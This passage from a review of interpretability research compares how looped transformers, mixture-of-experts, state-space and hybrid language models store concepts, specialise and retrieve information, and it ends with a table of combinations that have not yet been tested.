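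Models in one family can also have different architectures. Qwen2.5-32B, which Han and colleagues tested, is a dense transformer. But *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B uses standard attention in every fourth of its 64 layers and a recurrent mechanism with a fixed-size memory in the other 48. Neel Nanda's team repeated parts of Anthropic's workspace study on this model, with partial success. This is some evidence that the J-space isn't limited to the standard transformer, though the architecture might partly explain the team's weaker results on two-step questions.

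### Two ways to loop a transformer

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, asked whether a workspace also forms in transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. This repetition makes them more like the brain, which has feedback loops.

Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its whole stack of 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer applications. It was trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and repeats only a core of four layers, with two unrepeated layers before it and two after it. With 16 passes through the core, this makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer applications. The first two layers feed their encoding of the prompt into the core at every pass. Huginn's training scored only the final output.

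The Jacobian lens needs a sequence of distinct layers, so Wang and Reid "unrolled" the loops and counted each run of a layer separately. If we number loops and layers from 0, layer $\ell$ in loop $s$ of Ouro becomes virtual layer

$$v = 48s+\ell$$

Layer 10 therefore appears as virtual layers 10, 58, 106 and 154. The researchers could then fit the lens in the usual way, with any later virtual layer as its target.

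The lens showed only punctuation in Ouro's first three loops when its target was the model's final state, but it showed meaningful concepts in those loops when its target was the end of each loop. Wang and Reid therefore fitted a separate lens for each loop of Ouro, and lenses with targets at several points in Huginn's core.

### Why concepts don't cross Ouro's loop boundaries

One prompt was a question about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first loop, the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second loop and stayed in the third and fourth. For an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the top prediction by the end of the first loop.

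"Italy" is present in both the second and third loops, but the average Jacobian from one to the other doesn't carry it across. The signal for "Italy" falls to about a tenth of its value in the third loop, and is no stronger than the signal for a control word. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which requires each loop to end with a prediction. Each loop therefore converts its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop re-encodes them nonlinearly.

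Their claim that the concept is destroyed at the boundary between loops and then derived again is stronger than the evidence allows. Ouro doesn't feed the prompt back in, so everything the third loop uses to arrive at "Italy" must already be present in some form at the end of the second. The test shows only that no single linear translation, averaged over many prompts, connects the two loops.

The boundaries also limit the effect of edits. The researchers swapped one concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match. The swap worked in 38% of 192 trials when applied in loops 2 to 4, but in only 21% when applied in loop 2 alone. When the loop-2 swap failed, the new answer typically rose to seventh place at the end of that loop, then fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first place.

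Later loops can evidently repair some damage. When the researchers deleted one concept's direction in loop 2 alone, Ouro still gave all 42 answers it had previously got right. When they instead deleted the ten J-space directions that best described each state in that loop, only 6 of the 42 answers were still correct. Deleting ten random directions in loops 2 to 4 left 37 correct, so general disruption alone does not explain the drop to 6.

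### Huginn's two-pass window

For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" appears by Huginn's second or third pass and remains readable through all 16. But each lens reveals it only in the one or two passes before its target. Over longer distances, the effects of a small change vary so much between prompts that they nearly cancel out when averaged.

Edits also work better near the end of the core. Swapping a concept there changed the answer in 25 of 192 trials, as many as swapping it in three places at once. Swapping it a few passes earlier worked in only five.

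Although "Tokyo" persists for a long time, the core seems to recompute the answer continually from the prompt and to retain old content for only about two passes. When Wang and Reid stopped feeding the encoded prompt into the core halfway through, the answer's typical rank in the lens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to chance. This test alone is not conclusive, because the core never ran without that input during training. In a better test, they replaced the encoding with that of a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement came as late as pass 12.

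### What the looped models can report

The table compares the looped models with Qwen3.6-27B, which Wang and Reid call their standard transformer, although it is a hybrid.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a concept that the model is about to report | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Insert an unrelated concept and ask for a report | None reported | 31% | 0 of 97 |
| Swap the intermediate concept in a two-step question | 52% | 29% | 6% |
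| Two-step questions answered correctly without a swap | 63% | 48% | 28% |

When the researchers replaced a concept that Huginn had already computed, the new concept was among Huginn's top five answers in 124 of 126 trials. But when they inserted a concept that Huginn was not computing, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 tokens. Wang and Reid connect success on inserted concepts with training at every loop, because Ouro is the only one of the three models trained this way.

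That can't be the only way for a model to acquire this ability. In Anthropic's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often named inserted concepts, and Wang and Reid classify Claude as a standard transformer, which has no loops. With only one trained model of each kind, the comparison can't separate the effects of looping, size and training. The 98% may also be less impressive than it seems, because the swap acts in Huginn's last few passes, where the state is fairly close to output words.

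Recurrence didn't produce the sharp switch between concepts that the neural version of the theory predicts. When one input concept was gradually changed into another, Qwen switched abruptly (transition width 0.10), while the recurrent model Ouro changed much more gradually (0.55). A version of Ouro with further training in reasoning had a width of 0.20, so training affects this property too.

The looped models therefore have readable concepts that influence their answers, as Claude does. Researchers haven't tested whether these models also have separate neurons for language and reasoning.

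### Do experts have subjects?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in some or all layers with many smaller blocks called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a score and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If $x$ is the token's vector, the output is

$$y=\sum_{e\in\text{top }k}p_e(x)\,E_e(x)$$

where $E_e$ is expert $e$ and $p_e$ is the weight that the router gives it. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for two chosen experts, the layer adds 60% of one output to 40% of the other and skips the remaining experts. In another design, which *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) describes, each expert chooses tokens instead. Despite the name, nobody normally assigns a subject to an expert.

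The evidence that experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise in broad subjects is weak, although they look like ready-made modules. A 2024 study of Mixtral found that routing varied little between kinds of text and followed syntax more closely than topic. *RouterInterp* (2026) obtained a similar result with a newer model, and proposes that a single expert handles many small, unrelated kinds of text. If these are spread evenly across broad subjects, the expert will show no preference for any subject. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in the late layers of the open model OLMoE do perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical formulas.

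Other researchers had reported that some experts do prefer particular domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, reconcile the two views by looking at neurons inside the experts. They scored each neuron in six models by its total contribution to the layer's output over all the tokens $t$ in a domain:

$$I_i=\lVert w_i\rVert\sqrt{\sum_t\left[p(t)\,a_i(t)\right]^2}$$

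Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_i$ is the direction it writes, and $p$ is the router's weight for the neuron's expert, or zero if the router doesn't select that expert. The researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. Two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% expected for random sets.

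Neurons exclusive to one domain are spread unevenly across experts that serve several domains. For a given domain, between 13% and 23% of experts had significantly more than their share of its exclusive neurons, and together these experts contained 66% to 83% of those neurons. The router also sent more of that domain's tokens to these experts. An expert can therefore be partly specialised for a domain without being a module for it.

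This separation is only partly comparable with the one Han and colleagues found, because Zhou and colleagues' within-domain figure compares two samples of similar text rather than two different tasks, and their method ranks neurons by activity. Ablation did confirm, however, that the models rely on the top-ranked neurons. Task format also had a large effect. For the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free text shared only 35% of their neurons on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. Repeating Han and colleagues' 46 tasks in these models would show whether different kinds of reasoning separate as well.

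### Imposing brain-like experts

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2026) built the division into a pretrained language model by splitting its layers into four experts that correspond to brain networks, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. They then trained the model further on a sequence of material that encouraged each expert to specialise.

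Because the researchers know what each expert is for, they can test the effect of removing it. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* reports substantial drops in performance when experts are removed. The design also gives users some control over the model's outputs. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the model matched or outperformed comparable models on tests of mathematics and reasoning and on a test of similarity to human behaviour, so imposed modules don't have to make a model worse. This is little evidence about whether an ordinary model would develop such modules, since the training was designed to produce them.

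The model is also useful for checking localizers, because we know in advance which expert each one should find. The language localizer picked out units in the language expert, and the multiple-demand localizer mainly found the logic expert. But the theory-of-mind localizer didn't find the social expert, and AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to its small set of stories. Its mixed results in ordinary models are therefore harder to interpret, since it can evidently miss specialised units that exist.

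### Retrieval from a fixed-size state

State-space models, such as those in the Mamba family, have no attention heads that look back at earlier tokens. They compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size and update it with each token. Linear attention works similarly, and its simplest form shows why exact retrieval is difficult. It stores each item's value $v$ under a key $k$ by adding their product to a matrix, then reads the matrix with a query $q$:

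$$S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,\qquad S_tq=\sum_{i\le t}(k_i\cdot q)\,v_i$$

Suppose the query's product is 1 with the right key and 0.6 with another key. The output is $v_1+0.6v_2$, in which the wrong item has 37.5% of the weight. An ordinary attention head that scored the same two keys 10 and 6 would give the right item 98% of the weight. Practical models add rules for fading or overwriting old content, but as more items are stored, they still have to share the same space.

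State-space models seem to retrieve information much as transformers do. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes a mechanism with two kinds of head. A "gather" head summarises each segment of text, such as one answer option, at the segment's last token. An "aggregate" head in a later layer then picks the relevant summary. In a cut-down Llama model, disabling one of these heads reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 66% to 25%, the chance level.

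The researchers found counterparts to these heads in two Mamba models by treating the recurrent update as a form of attention. The Mamba heads select less sharply, so a model needs more of them. One aggregate head was enough for 98% of Llama's score, while Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. Falcon-Mamba is the more informative case because the other Mamba model was trained to imitate Llama, so we would expect the two to be similar.

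There is also some evidence that induction, the continuation of repeated patterns, occurs in other architectures, though different parts carry it out. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that, in small models trained to recall pairs, Mamba performs a form of induction within a single layer, whereas a transformer uses heads in two layers. In Mamba, a component that mixes neighbouring tokens does the job of the transformer's earlier head. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that induction in Mamba needs longer contexts to emerge.

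### How hybrids divide the work

Hybrid models combine a few attention layers with many recurrent ones. For example, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a model with standard attention in every fourth layer. The model scored higher than an all-attention version on eight of nine benchmarks. Hybrid models are well suited to testing whether retrieval becomes concentrated in particular parts of a network, because training could in principle place it in either type of layer.

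In hybrids that combine attention with state-space layers, retrieval depends mostly on attention. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) reports that disabling attention in three hybrids reduced retrieval accuracy to 0%, while keeping just 15% of the attention heads preserved it almost perfectly. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) studied a hybrid made from a small Llama model by keeping the 20 attention heads that were best at retrieval and converting the other 492 to state-space heads. Eleven of the 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 state-space heads. Because the 20 heads were chosen for retrieval, this division of labour is less surprising than one that develops during training.

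The recurrent layers still help determine what attention retrieves. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrid models a list such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood" and asked for one of the values. They then copied the output of one group of recurrent layers from a prompt about one key into a prompt about another. In 97% to 99% of cases, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answered with the value for the first key, although the text still asked about the second. The recurrent layers had built the query, and the next attention layer used it to look up the value.

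This role also appears in unrelated models. When layers from Qwen replaced the corresponding layers in Granite, an IBM hybrid with a different recurrent mechanism, retrieval accuracy recovered to 92–94% without changes to either model's weights. In larger Qwen models, several groups of recurrent layers share this role.

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, extended this to questions with two steps. A story says that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office. If we copy the model's state at the last token into a story where Alice is in the garden, the answer shows what the state contained. "Office" would mean the state already held the answer, while "garden" would mean it held "Alice" and the model still had to look up where she was. In hybrids with separate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward and attention converted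 her name into her location. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that conversion on one task, although only 4 of the 28 layers that move information between tokens were attention layers.

In four of seven hybrids, however, changing a fact in the recurrent memory after the last attention layer multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect is modest, but it contradicts the claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

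### Is the recurrent state a controller?

Changing the query changes which item a hybrid model retrieves. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) found in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* that the recurrent state can also change how the model responds. They gave a Qwen hybrid and a Falcon hybrid a context, kept either only what attention had stored or only the recurrent state, and then asked a question.

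With only attention's store, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at recalling items. With only the recurrent state, they recalled no items exactly, but they followed an instruction to answer in a certain language 70% to 80% as well as normal. They almost never followed that instruction with only attention's store, even though a model could correctly name French as the requested language and still answer in English.

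Deleting either store puts a model in an unusual state, which might cause some of these failures. The researchers therefore combined attention's store from one context with the recurrent state from a second. At least 99% of answers gave the value from the first context in the language requested in the second.

The recurrent state therefore changes the response while the stored facts stay the same, which is good evidence of a division between information and control. But the study tested only output language and persona, which are ways of speaking rather than operations such as sorting or finding an opposite. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) tested function vectors, which encode tasks, in two other hybrids and found that steering through attention had a stronger effect. A direct test would put "give the opposite" in one context and "translate into French" in another,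 then exchange their recurrent states.

### Which combinations remain untested

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that research on the inner workings of language models has focused on transformers. "Not tested" in the table means none of the studies discussed here includes that test.

| Architecture | Structure tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
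| Dense transformer | Separate neurons for language and three kinds of reasoning | Attribution patching and ablation | Clear for language and formal reasoning, weak for social reasoning |
| Looped transformer | Shared store | Jacobian lens, swaps and ablation | Present, but the loops limit reading and editing |
| Mixture of experts | Neurons and experts for each subject | Size of contribution, routing | Separate neurons spread across mixed experts |
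| Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners | Imposed brain-like experts | Ablation and localizers | Experts matter, but one localizer misses the social expert |
| State-space | Retrieval heads and induction | Ablation and tracing information | Similar functions, with less precise retrieval |
| Hybrid | Retrieval and choice of item | Ablation and copying states between prompts | Attention does most lookups, often with queries from recurrent layers |
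| Hybrid | Control of output language | Exchanging recurrent states | Follows the recurrent state |
| Hybrid | Shared store | Jacobian lens and swaps | Partly reproduced in one Qwen model |
| Looped, state-space and hybrid | Separate neurons for kinds of reasoning | – | Not tested |
| State-space and mixture of experts | Shared store | – | Not tested |
| Looped, state-space and hybrid | Units that respond to difficulty in every domain | – | Not tested |
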